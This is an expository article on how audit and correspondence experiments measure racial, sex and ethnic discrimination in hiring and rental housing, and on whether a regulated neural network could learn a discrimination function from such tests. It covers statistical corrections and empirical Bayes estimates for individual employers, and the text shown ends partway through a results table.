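# Estimating Social Discrimination from Empirical Tests with Regulated Deep Learning

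## The question and the ideas it depends on

Economists use the word discrimination for treating people unequally because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, which lawyers call a protected characteristic, when those people are alike in every respect that ought to matter. Researchers have measured discrimination by experiment since the 1970s. They send matched people, or matched applications, to the same landlord, employer or dealer and compare how each one fares. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered this method, according to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*. Such an experiment yields averages for the employers or landlords it reached. It is much less clear whether a model trained on these experiments, in particular a neural network working under explicit rules, could estimate how much discrimination to expect in an untested case.

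Suppose a company advertises for an office administrator, and a researcher sends it two applications with equivalent schooling, experience and references. One applicant is named Emily and the other Lakisha, names that American employers tend to read as White and Black, respectively. The company calls only Emily.

The pair shows that the company once treated two equally qualified applicants differently, but not that the name was the reason. The recruiter may have stopped reading after the first good application, or picked at random from a pile of forty. Suppose a company ignores names and calls back one application in ten. If its decisions on the two applications are independent, it will call back only Emily in 9 percent of such pairs (0.1 × 0.9) and only Lakisha in another 9 percent. If 1,000 such companies each received one pair, about 90 would look prejudiced against Black applicants by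 chance.

*Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) distinguishes two questions about discrimination. A court typically wants to know whether the employer would have called back a particular applicant under a different name, while a regulator looking ahead wants to know whether the employer's chance of calling back differs by name over many applications. The paper bases its definition on the regulator's question, so an employer discriminates when the callback probabilities for the two names differ, even if no applicant has yet lost a call because of it.

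### Direct and indirect discrimination

If the company ignored Lakisha because of her name, that is direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines this as treating one person less favourably than another would be treated in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the United States) does not require this difference in treatment. It occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary.

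Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020) give an example of each in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*. A company that refuses to hire women with young children discriminates directly. A company that promotes staff purely on customer satisfaction scores may discriminate indirectly, because customers tend to score women below men whose objective performance is similar. If the first company instead rejects anyone with a recent career break, it excludes mostly the same women without mentioning them. Criado and colleagues still count that as direct discrimination, in an implicit form.

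The American law on indirect discrimination goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful, reasoning that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

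The federal government now wants to narrow that rule. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June 2026, a practice with unequal effects creates liability only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The department's main argument is that liability for effects alone pushes employers to watch their racial totals and make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. The opposing view also has a long history. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, set out two defences of the disparate impact standard, that it can catch hidden motives and that it can stop practices that keep subordinated groups down, whatever anyone intended. The Justice Department accepts only the first. The federal employment regulator has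 also moved to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers still face disparate impact liability under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

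### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists classify discrimination by its cause. In Gary Becker's 1957 model of taste-based discrimination, some employers dislike employing Black workers who are exactly as productive as White ones, and will give up profit to avoid it. An employer who turns down a capable woman because he prefers the company of men is also practicing taste-based discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) reviews Kenneth Arrow's standard objection that unprejudiced firms should earn more and eventually take over the market. In later models, job search is slow and costly, so prejudiced firms can survive. Even unprejudiced firms then have a reason to offer Black workers less, because those workers have fewer good alternatives to wait for.

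Statistical discrimination can occur without any dislike of a group. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, the employer cares only about productivity but sees only an imperfect signal of it, so he relies partly on his beliefs about the applicant's group. Suppose he scores applications out of 100 and believes that true productivity averages 65 in group A and 60 in group B. If the score and the group average deserve equal weight, he predicts 67.5 for an applicant from A who scores 70, and 65 for an applicant from B with the same score. An employer who passes over a woman because he thinks women leave the workforce more often is reasoning this way. Employers may also be wrong about the group averages, and a growing body of theory deals with such false beliefs.

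The prediction gap in that example shrinks as the signal improves, because the prediction relies less on the group average when the score is reliable. Statistical discrimination should therefore be weaker where applications contain checkable evidence. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) models a related idea, that discrimination rises with the share of hiring decisions that rest on subjective judgement. But subjective judgement also leaves more room for prejudice, so a larger gap in such jobs would not show whether it came from statistical discrimination or prejudice.

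Experiments rarely show whether discrimination comes from dislike or from using race as a source of information. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did. The gap could reflect animus, but dealers could equally have used race, rightly or wrongly, as a clue to how much a customer would pay. The distinction matters little in American law because the ban on disparate treatment covers both, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain. It matters more for predicting discrimination in new cases, because better information can close a gap caused by poor information but may not close one caused by dislike.

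### The discrimination function

The quantity that a model would have to learn is a difference between two probabilities:

d(x) = P(favourable | x, group A) − P(favourable | x, group B)

Here x describes the job, the place and the applicant, and "favourable" stands for the outcome under study, such as a call from the employer. The vertical bar means "given". If a company calls back 12 percent of applications of a certain kind with White names and 10 percent with Black names, d for that kind of application is 0.02, or two percentage points. A negative d means the employer favours group B.

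The same difference, d, can be estimated from the pairs in which the company calls only one applicant. With those rates and independent decisions, the company calls only Emily in 10.8 percent of pairs (0.12 × 0.90) and only Lakisha in 8.8 percent (0.10 × 0.88). Most of these results are due to chance, but the two percentages differ by exactly two points. Over enough pairs, the chance results in each direction cancel out, leaving d.

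Estimating d as a function of x is useful only if d varies with x, which it does. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, found an average contact gap (the difference between two groups' rates of being contacted) of 2.1 percentage points between White and Black names. The standard deviation between companies was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the gap. The gap also varies with the kind of work. Braun and colleagues sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates and found that callbacks in management occupations were 28 to 43 percent lower for several groups, including Black men, Black women and White women. Those figures are relative, whereas d is measured in percentage points. A shortfall of 30 percent is three points where employers call back one applicant in ten, and nine points where they call back three in ten.

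A discrimination profile is a set of values of d for one decision-maker, place or group across several characteristics or settings. A city's profile might include the gaps by ethnicity and by disability, each measured in both office jobs and rented housing. *Different Market, Same Treatment* (2026) already provides something close to a global profile. This meta-analysis of correspondence tests (experiments with fictitious applications) from 2000 to 2024 compares hiring with housing on five protected characteristics: ethnic background, gender, disability or ill health, sexual orientation and the social class a person comes from.

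The formula for d captures direct discrimination but misses indirect discrimination. Suppose an employer in Duke Power's position hires one in ten applicants with a high school diploma and nobody without one. If 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have the diploma, the employer hires 6 percent of A's applicants and 3 percent of B's. That is a ratio of one half, far below the four-fifths that US regulators have used as a warning threshold. But the diploma is part of x, and applicants with the same diploma status have the same chance of being hired whichever group they belong to. So d is zero everywhere, even though the employer may still be breaking the law. The formula can also miss systemic discrimination, the disparity that results from earlier or surrounding decisions, if, for example, fewer people in group B hold diplomas because their schools were worse.

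### Why there is no true label

For a single application, Kline and Walters treat the employer's response as a function of the name on it. There are only four possibilities:

| Would call Emily | Would call Lakisha | Difference | Researcher sees if Emily applies | Researcher sees if Lakisha applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Call | Call |
| Yes | No | +1 | Call | Silence |
| No | Yes | −1 | Silence | Call |
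| No | No | 0 | Silence | Silence |

The researcher can put only one name on the application, so they see only one of the last two columns. If the employer calls Emily, the researcher can't tell from that reply whether the first row applies, where there is no discrimination, or the second, where there is.

Sending the same application twice does not solve this problem, because a recruiter who receives two identical résumés under different names will notice. If the researcher changes the details, the applications are no longer the same, and if she waits a month, the vacancy may be gone. The first application can also affect the response to the second, as when an employer calls the first qualified person and ignores everyone after. The researcher can instead assign names at random across many applications. This makes the two sets of applications alike on average, so the difference between their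 callback rates estimates the average of d, although the value of d for any one application remains unknown.

This matters because of how a neural network learns. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a description of a case as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold. It repeats this over several layers to produce a single number. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. Training uses examples that come with the right answer, called the label, and measures the error, for instance as the square of the difference between output and label. An algorithm then works out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that two algorithms are involved, a "trainer"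 that works through the data and the function it produces, which gives answers about new cases. The labels are the trainer's only source of right answers, and there are no labels for d(x).

The obvious approach is to train a network on outcomes the researcher can observe. Each application in a correspondence test has a description x, a name, and a label of 1 for a callback or 0 for no callback. A network that minimises squared error on these labels learns to output the callback probability. The difference between its outputs for the same x under each name is an estimate of d(x).

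That works in principle, but the training rewards accurate predictions of callbacks rather than accurate estimates of discrimination. Suppose the company that calls back 12 percent of White names and 10 percent of Black names receives equal numbers of each. A network that ignores names and always answers 11 percent has an average squared error of 0.0979, while one that gives the exact rate for each group has an error of 0.0978. Almost all the error comes from the unpredictability of single replies, so a network can predict callbacks very well by this measure and be useless for estimating discrimination. The usual test, which compares the network's answers with the truth on examples set aside from training, cannot reveal the fault because the true value of d is missing from those examples too. Explicit rules of the kind that Andrés García-Camino proposes under the name regulated deep learning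 can restrict what goes into a network and who trains it, but they cannot supply that missing value.

### What a positive answer needs

The tests have to be valid, because the network can't correct for an experiment that varied the wrong thing. If employers take the name Lakisha as a sign that an applicant is from a poor family as well as Black, the network will learn the combined effect, and the estimated effect of race will include both.

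There also has to be enough data. With callback rates near 11 percent, it takes roughly 2,000 applications under each name to bring the standard error of the gap down to one percentage point, which is barely enough to tell a two-point gap from zero. Those applications give only one value of d, and an experiment as large as Braun and colleagues', if it compared only two groups, could cover about nine kinds of case at that precision. A network might do better by using what it learns about clerks in Ohio to estimate the gap for clerks in Indiana, but the Indiana estimate would then depend on the two cases really being similar.

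The last requirement is a concept that a number can capture, and more data will not help meet it. The researchers in the car experiment matched their testers' age, education, clothes and script, but not their accents. People who regard accent as part of what it means to be Black or White in America will think that was right, while people who regard it as a separate trait will say it confounded the comparison. The two groups would run different experiments and could get different values of d, but both would call the result racial discrimination.

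## How discrimination tests are run and what they measure

### In-person paired tests

In an in-person paired test, researchers choose openings, such as advertised jobs or flats, and send two matched testers of different race or sex to each one. In the car-bargaining experiment, both testers went to the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model. They also arrived in similar rented cars and had memorised answers to a long list of questions a dealer might ask, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*. A careful design also randomises which tester goes first, so that neither group gains from arriving early.

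When the opening is a job, each test can end in four ways. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, gives the counts from three American experiments with Black and White testers:

| City | Tests | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the White tester | Only the Black tester | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 5.1 points |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 13.3 points |
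| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 | −3.4 points |

The net gap is the share of tests in which only the White tester succeeded minus the share in which only the Black tester succeeded. It equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Heckman stresses that employers in Chicago and Denver treated the two testers alike about 86 percent of the time, and he sees only a slight preference for White applicants. But in most of those cases the employer rejected both testers, which is weak evidence of how it chooses when it does hire. In Washington the White testers got 86 jobs and the Black testers got 54, or 37 percent fewer. The gap in Chicago is much less certain, with a standard error of about 2.7 points.

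The results also depend heavily on who the testers are. A single Denver pair produced ten of the twelve cases in which only the Black tester got the job. Without that pair, Denver's gap is 5.4 points in favour of White testers. Those ten results may have been luck, or one of the two testers may have interviewed better. Training can distort the results too. The Urban Institute, the research organisation behind the Chicago and Washington tests, told its testers during training that discrimination was pervasive in the United States. Neumark recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) that critics worried testers would then unconsciously behave in ways that produced the expected result.

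### Correspondence tests

Fictitious applications remove the tester. The best-known early example in American hiring is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's experiment, published in 2004. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, generally sending two stronger and two weaker ones per advertisement, and put a Black-sounding name on one of the stronger and one of the weaker résumés. Employers called back close to 10 percent of applicants with White-sounding names and about 3 percentage points fewer of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name thus brought 50 percent more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would bring.

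Kline and colleagues ran a far larger experiment between 2019 and 2021 that shows how a modern test is run. They started from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and split holding companies into brands that hire through their own websites. They kept 108 companies that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many places. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, so that one biased manager or unusual town could not determine a company's result.

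Software then filled out the applications, giving each fictitious applicant a local high school, two or three relevant past jobs and, half the time, an associate degree (a two-year college qualification). It also completed any personality test so that the applicant would pass. It drew all these details at random and independently of race.

The researchers signaled race with first names for which more than 90 percent of bearers belonged to one group. Some names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and others from North Carolina speeding tickets. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, one pair every day or two, and randomly chose which application in each pair got the Black name. Names also conveyed sex. Dates of birth implied ages from 22 to 58, and some résumés listed a club for LGBTQ students or the applicant's pronouns.

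The researchers then monitored the phone numbers and email addresses they had assigned, and counted any attempt to contact the applicant within 30 days. If a store contacted three of its four White applicants and two of its four Black applicants, its contact gap was 25 percentage points. A company's gap is the average over its vacancies. A single store's gap is almost uninformative, since contacting one more or one fewer applicant changes it by 25 points, but averaging over more stores reduces the error.

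### What the 83,000 applications showed

Employers contacted the applicant for about 24 percent of the more than 83,000 applications. The contact rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and it was higher for White names in 12 of the 13 months in which applications went out.

The gap is 9 percent of the Black contact rate, compared with 36 percent in an earlier meta-analysis of American experiments. In percentage points, it is close to the gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 in two other recent experiments. Those gaps were larger relative to the Black contact rate, at 23 and 17 percent, because employers in those experiments contacted a smaller share of applicants.

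The standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies excludes sampling error. Even if all 108 companies had the same true gap, their measured gaps would differ by chance, so Kline and colleagues estimated how much of the spread came from this noise and subtracted it. As a check, they compared the same company's gaps across waves of the experiment and across states, where the noise is independent. This gave standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8 points, respectively, so the differences between companies are fairly stable over time and place.

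Most companies discriminated mildly against Black names, and a few discriminated heavily. The worst fifth of companies accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. This variation is relevant to another of Heckman's objections, that such tests survey the average firm, while the discrimination workers encounter in the market depends on the marginal firm. If some employers barely discriminate, Black applicants may be able to avoid the worst ones, and an average over all employers would then overstate the discrimination they face. But applicants would need to know which employers to avoid, and estimating how much each company discriminates requires further statistical analysis.

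For sex, discrimination by individual companies largely cancelled out in the average. Employers contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points either way. But the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points, larger than for race. If half of all companies favoured men by 2.7 points and the other half favoured women by 2.7, the average would be zero and the standard deviation 2.7, although every company discriminated. The real distribution is smoother but roughly symmetric around zero. For race, by contrast, the data are consistent with every company either favouring White names or treating the two groups equally.

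Industry accounted for about half of the variation between companies, for both race and sex. Location explained very little. The standard deviation of the racial gap between states was 0.9 points, and nearly all of it disappeared once Kline and colleagues adjusted for which companies were hiring in each state. Job titles also explained no detectable further variation once the company was known. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences between occupations, but Kline and colleagues sampled only entry-level jobs and caution that titles may matter more in the wider labour market. A model trained on their data alone would have little basis for learning how discrimination differs between clerks and managers.

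Applicants over 40 lost 0.6 points. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men, so a model that added a fixed race effect to a fixed sex effect would be wrong for both Black women and Black men. The experiment found no significant average penalty for listing an LGBTQ club, but because only a tenth of the résumés listed one, that estimate is about three times less precise than the one for race.

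### A rental test in Madrid

Researchers have also run this kind of test outside hiring, using a messaging app. San Millán, Polavieja and Gamundí (2025), in *Rental housing discrimination against Chinese minorities in Spain*, contacted 1,600 private landlords in Madrid between January and April 2021. Each weekday they collected new advertisements from Idealista, Spain's most popular rental site, and messaged the landlords on WhatsApp that afternoon. Each landlord received messages from two young men, in random order and 30 to 60 minutes apart.

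One applicant was always named Antonio García and had a photograph of a White man. The other had a photograph of an East Asian man and was named either Wei Chen, with a profile line entirely in Chinese characters, or Manuel Chen, with a profile line that included the word "Madrid". Each version of the Chinese-background applicant contacted 800 landlords. A positive reply meant an invitation to view the flat or another clear sign of interest.

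| | Positive replies to Antonio García | Positive replies to the other applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Chen | 88.5% | 81.1% | 7.4 points |
| Manuel Chen | 91.1% | 87.4% | 3.8 points |

The two Chens shared a face, so San Millán and colleagues conclude that landlords reacted mainly to a perceived lack of cultural assimilation and that appearance played a minor role. The claim about assimilation is well supported, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of the first name and the profile line, which changed together. The claim about appearance is less certain because no applicant combined the East Asian face with a fully Spanish name. Manuel Chen's 3.8-point difference could come from his face, his surname, the Chinese characters that remained in his profile, or a combination of these.

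In messages to half of the landlords, both applicants also mentioned a permanent job contract or a bank guarantee and said they would live alone. If landlords were using ethnicity as a clue to whether a tenant could pay, this information should have narrowed the gap. The gap barely changed, falling from 7.8 points to 7.0 for Wei Chen and from 4.0 to 3.5 for Manuel Chen. San Millán and colleagues take this as evidence of prejudice or implicit bias and against statistical discrimination. It does count against worries about rent, but landlords might hold other beliefs about foreign tenants that a bank guarantee would not dispel, for instance that they will be hard to communicate with.

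### Faces made by a computer

The Madrid photographs came from an image generator, so no real person's face was used. The researchers surveyed 167 people to find pairs of faces that were equally attractive and likeable, and another 100 to match them for age. But they used only one face for each group, so if landlords disliked something else about that face, that dislike would count as discrimination.

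Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024), in *LinkedOut?*, avoided this by generating a different face for each of more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles. Their generator represents a face as a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for many young Black men and for many young White men, and took the difference. Adding or subtracting this difference changed the race of a face but kept the same expression, hairstyle, clothes and background. They gave the profiles names common among both Black and White Americans, such as Michael, so that only the picture indicated race.

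Before the experiment, about 500 online participants tried to pick out computer-generated faces. They flagged 12 percent of the generated White faces and 14 percent of the generated Black faces as fake, compared with 15 percent of photographs of real people, so the generated faces passed as real. They also rated the Black and White faces similarly for intelligence, trustworthiness and appearance.

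The researchers then used the profiles to send connection requests to nearly 20,000 LinkedIn users. Each user received one request from a Black profile and one from a White profile, four weeks apart. To avoid arousing suspicion, the researchers did not send the same user requests from both faces in a matching pair. They instead sent requests from the two faces to comparable groups of users. Users accepted 26 percent of requests from White profiles and 23 percent of those from Black profiles. Because the users were individuals with public CVs, the researchers could also compare how different groups of users treated the profiles, which a test of company hiring portals cannot do. The gap was larger among women and younger users than among men and older users.

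Researchers also use edited faces to study judgements based on the face itself. In *From Deception to Perception*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) edited 100 photographs of people in pain to change the skin tone, the age or both, giving 400 images in all. Paid raters on crowdsourcing sites scored how much pain each face expressed. They scored the White versions about 10 percent higher, even though software found no significant change in the position of the facial features. Clinicians deciding on treatment might judge differently.

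Liu and colleagues changed only skin tone, because changing facial features might have changed how much pain the face appeared to show. Evsyukova and colleagues changed both skin tone and features. A network trained on both sets of results would therefore learn from two different treatments, both labeled as race. This problem would arise even if an experimenter could vary race on its own, which is a separate question.

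### What a name signals besides race

Employers may infer social class from a name like Lakisha, and distinctively Black names differ in the average income and education of the parents who choose them. Some employers may just prefer familiar names. Others may not look at the name, in which case the measured gap understates how differently employers treat applicants when they notice race.

Kline and colleagues tested for such effects by comparing first names within each combination of race and sex. If employers were reacting to social class, Black names typical of poorer families should have done worse than Black names typical of richer ones. The differences between names were no larger than chance would produce, and the same was true of surnames.

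That evidence is helpful but limited. Each of the 76 first names appeared on roughly 1,100 applications, so each name's contact rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Real differences of about one point, half the size of the racial gap, could easily have gone unnoticed. More importantly, the comparison can only detect distinctions that employers make among Black names. If an employer associated every distinctively Black name with poverty and treated them all alike, the comparison would miss it.

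The LinkedIn experiment avoids this problem because its Black and White profiles used the same pool of names and had matching CVs. The relative gap was still 13 percent. Users might also infer class from a face, but the result makes it hard to argue that unusual names alone explain such gaps.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a perfectly executed test can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Their argument concerns the part of an applicant's productivity that the résumé does not reveal. Suppose this hidden part averages zero in both groups but varies more in group A, with a standard deviation of 1.5, than in group B, with a standard deviation of 1. (The corresponding variances, 2.25 and 1, come from Heckman's own illustration.) Employers call anyone whose visible and hidden productivity together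 reach a certain bar, and they set the same bar for everyone. If the hidden part follows a normal distribution, the callback rates depend on how good a résumé the researchers send:

| Visible quality of the résumé | Group A called | Group B called | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the bar | 25% | 16% | 9 points in favour of A |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1 unit above the bar | 75% | 84% | 9 points in favour of B |

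Applicants with a weak résumé meet the employer's standard only if they have unusual hidden strengths, which are more common in group A. Applicants with a strong résumé fall short only if they have serious hidden weaknesses, which are also more common in group A. A researcher who sent weak résumés would therefore report discrimination against B, while one who sent strong résumés would report discrimination against A. Sending more applications of the same quality would not correct this.

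An employer reading a paper application cannot see the hidden part, so the percentages in the table need a further assumption. One assumption Neumark suggests is that each employer guesses the hidden part, and that the guesses for each group vary as much as the true values for that group.

Neumark also proposed a way to remove the bias, which works if the researchers send résumés of varying quality. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then the model is

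P(callback | A) = Φ(βx − c)

P(callback | B) = Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ)

where x is the visible quality of the résumé, β is how much employers value it, c is the bar, and σ is the standard deviation of hidden productivity in group B relative to group A. The number to find is γ, which is negative if employers mark down group B. If every résumé has the same quality, there are only two callback rates to work with, and a difference between them could come from γ or from σ. But when quality varies, the same improvement moves group A by β and group B by β/σ on the normal scale. The ratio of those two responses is σ, and once σ is known, γ follows.

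In the example, improving the résumé from one unit below the bar to the bar raises group A's callback rate by 0.67 on the normal scale and group B's by 1. So σ is 0.67, the true ratio of 1 to 1.5. The γ that fits the callback rates is zero, so the method correctly finds no discrimination.

The correction relies on β being the same for both groups. If employers value a degree less when a Black applicant holds it, Black applicants will gain less from having one, and the method will count this discrimination as greater hidden variance. Neumark points out that the assumption is partly testable when résumés vary in several ways. Unequal variance shrinks the effect of every qualification by the same factor, so uneven shrinkage would suggest that employers distrust certain credentials. The check would miss employers who discount all of a Black applicant's credentials by the same proportion. The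 method also assumes normal distributions and a simple hiring threshold.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit the method because the résumés they sent were of two quality levels. The better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White applicants, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants. Using the full set of résumé characteristics, Neumark estimated that hidden productivity varied 1.37 times as much among Black applicants as among White applicants. Since most résumés fell below the standard for a callback, this extra variance would have helped Black applicants and concealed some of the discrimination against them. He estimated that employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callback rate by 8.6 percentage points, and that the extra variance offset 6.2 of those points.

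The correction raised the estimate of discrimination here but made it much less precise. The standard error rose from 0.6 to 3.8 points, so the plausible range runs from about 1 to 16 points. The data also do not establish that the variances differ.

Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied the method to all ten experiments they could find with suitable data. The findings of the four housing studies were robust to it. In the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate that falls to near zero casts doubt on the original finding, but a loss of significance alone may reflect the method's added imprecision, as the wide range for Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suggests.

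Researchers also disagree about whether a gap due to unequal variance is discrimination. Neumark considers it largely an artefact of the test, because researchers send a narrow range of résumés while real applicants vary widely. He adds that, as far as he knows, legal scholars do not treat decisions based on differences in variance as discriminatory. Kline and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment "however motivated". In their view, an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision has nominally broken the law.

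The discrimination function d(x) likewise leaves out the employer's reason. But the objection still matters for learning d(x). In the table, d is positive for weak résumés and negative for strong ones. A network trained only on tests with weak résumés could not learn that the sign reverses, so the tests need to cover the range of applicants to whom people will apply its estimates.

### After the first contact

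A correspondence test ends at the callback because the applicant is fictitious and cannot attend an interview. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018) combined 12 studies, covering more than 8,300 applications, that followed applicants through to job offers. Applicants from the majority group received 52 percent more callbacks and 128 percent more job offers than comparable minority applicants.

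Suppose employers call back 100 minority applicants and make offers to 20 of them. From an equally large pool of majority applicants, they call back 152 and make about 46 offers. Among applicants called back, 20 percent of the minority and 30 percent of the majority then receive offers, so the later stage adds a disadvantage about as large as the first. Studies that measure offers have to rely on live testers, who are hard to match, and some of the extra gap could come from differences between the testers.

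The LinkedIn experiment found the opposite pattern. After building the networks, Evsyukova and colleagues swapped the photographs on half of the profiles, so that some people who had accepted a White profile now saw a Black one, and vice versa. They then sent 3,319 messages asking for career advice. Given the same network, Black and White profiles received replies equally often, and the advice was equally useful. Black profiles could still expect less help overall, because fewer people had accepted them. However, answering a message is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone, and everyone who was messaged had already accepted at least one of the profiles.

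Quillian and colleagues found that the additional discrimination between interview and offer was uncorrelated with the amount at the callback stage. An employer that treats applications even-handedly may therefore still discriminate among the people it interviews, and researchers cannot estimate the gap in offers by multiplying the gap predicted by a model trained on callbacks by a fixed number.

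## Estimating how much a single employer discriminates

A company receives four equally good applications, two with White names and two with Black names, and calls only the two applicants with White names. If it had ignored names and picked two applicants at random, it would have chosen that pair one time in six, so this result alone is only weak evidence of discrimination. Researchers who have sent similar applications to thousands of other jobs also know how often employers in general respond this way, which helps them judge this company.

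Suppose 600 employers each call exactly two of their four applicants. If none of them cared about race, about 100 would call only the two White applicants. Suppose 200 do. The smallest number of discriminators that could explain this is 120. They would all have to call the two White applicants every time, while 80 of the other 480 employers made the same choice by chance. In that case, 120 of the 200 employers who called only White applicants, or 60 percent, discriminate. If some discriminators occasionally call a Black applicant, it takes more of them to produce the same 200, so 60 percent is a minimum.

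Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. As in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, a starting belief about how common discrimination is gets updated with the employer's replies, but here that starting belief is estimated from the replies of all the other employers.

A conventional significance test uses only the employer's own replies, so when few employers discriminate, most of those it flags can be innocent. If 100 of 10,000 jobs discriminate and a test at the 5 percent level catches all of them, it will also flag 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 jobs. About 83 percent of the accusations would be false. Kline and Walters (2021) prove in *Supplement to "Reasonable Doubt"* that a rule based on the probability of discrimination avoids this problem. If a regulator investigates only jobs where that probability exceeds 80 percent, fewer than 20 percent of its investigations should concern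 innocent employers, provided the probabilities are right.

### The model

Kline and Walters give each job two callback probabilities, p_w for White names and p_b for Black names. They treat each job's pair of probabilities as a random draw from an unknown distribution, G, which describes the whole population of jobs. Each reply is then like the toss of a weighted coin. If the researchers send n_w White and n_b Black applications, the chance of c_w and c_b callbacks is

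P(c_w, c_b | p_w, p_b) = C(n_w, c_w) p_w^c_w (1 − p_w)^(n_w − c_w) × C(n_b, c_b) p_b^c_b (1 − p_b)^(n_b − c_b)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a job discriminates (that p_w and p_b differ), given its replies, is

P(p_w ≠ p_b | c_w, c_b) = (share of jobs that discriminate and reply this way) / (share of jobs that reply this way)

Researchers can estimate the bottom of this fraction by counting. The top depends on G, which they have to infer.

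The coin-toss assumption would fail if employers stopped calling once they had found a good applicant, or noticed the experiment partway through. Kline and Walters looked for signs of both. In one American experiment, the racial mix of the other three applications had no detectable effect on an applicant's chance of a callback. In a Mexican experiment that recorded the order of the applications, later applications were about as likely to get a callback as earlier ones. These checks cover at most eight applications per job, and Kline and Walters knew of no experiment that had sent more.

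### Why a few applications cannot reveal G

Imagine two populations of jobs. In the first, every job calls back 12 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants. In the second, five jobs in six call back 12 percent of everyone, while the sixth calls back 12 percent of White applicants and never calls a Black one. If researchers send one application of each kind to every job, the two populations produce identical results:

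| | Every job discriminates mildly | One job in six refuses all Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Calls both applicants | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Calls only the White applicant | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Calls only the Black applicant | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Calls neither | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Would call both of two Black applicants | 1.0% | 1.2% |

A second Black application to each job would distinguish these populations, as the last row shows, but adding more jobs would not, however many were added. The chance that both Black applicants to a job are called is p_b², so with a second application researchers can estimate the average of p_b² across jobs as well as the average of p_b. In general, with n_w White and n_b Black applications per job, they can estimate the averages of p_w^i × p_b^j, called moments, for powers i up to n_w and j up to n_b. Two applications of each kind are enough to calculate the variance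 of the gap between p_w and p_b. Measuring whether the gap has a long tail on one side takes more applications per job.

A limited set of moments still does not determine the share of jobs where p_w and p_b are exactly equal. G is partially identified, meaning that several versions of it fit the data equally well. Kline and Walters therefore estimate the smallest share of jobs that could be discriminating. They divide the possible values of p_w and p_b into a grid of 810,000 points. A computer then finds the distribution over this grid that has the fewest discriminating jobs while still producing the estimated callback frequencies. There is no useful maximum, because a population where every job favours one race by a millionth of a point would look just like one where no job does.

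### Three experiments

Kline and Walters used the method on data from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and two others. In one, John Nunley and colleagues applied for jobs aimed at new American graduates. In the other, Eva Arceo-Gomez and Raymundo Campos-Vazquez compared male and female graduates in Mexico City.

| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap between jobs | Minimum share of jobs that discriminate |
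|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 1,112 | 4 | 3.1 points in favour of White names | 8.2 points | 13% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2,305 | 4 | 2.6 points in favour of White names | 10.2 points | 36% |
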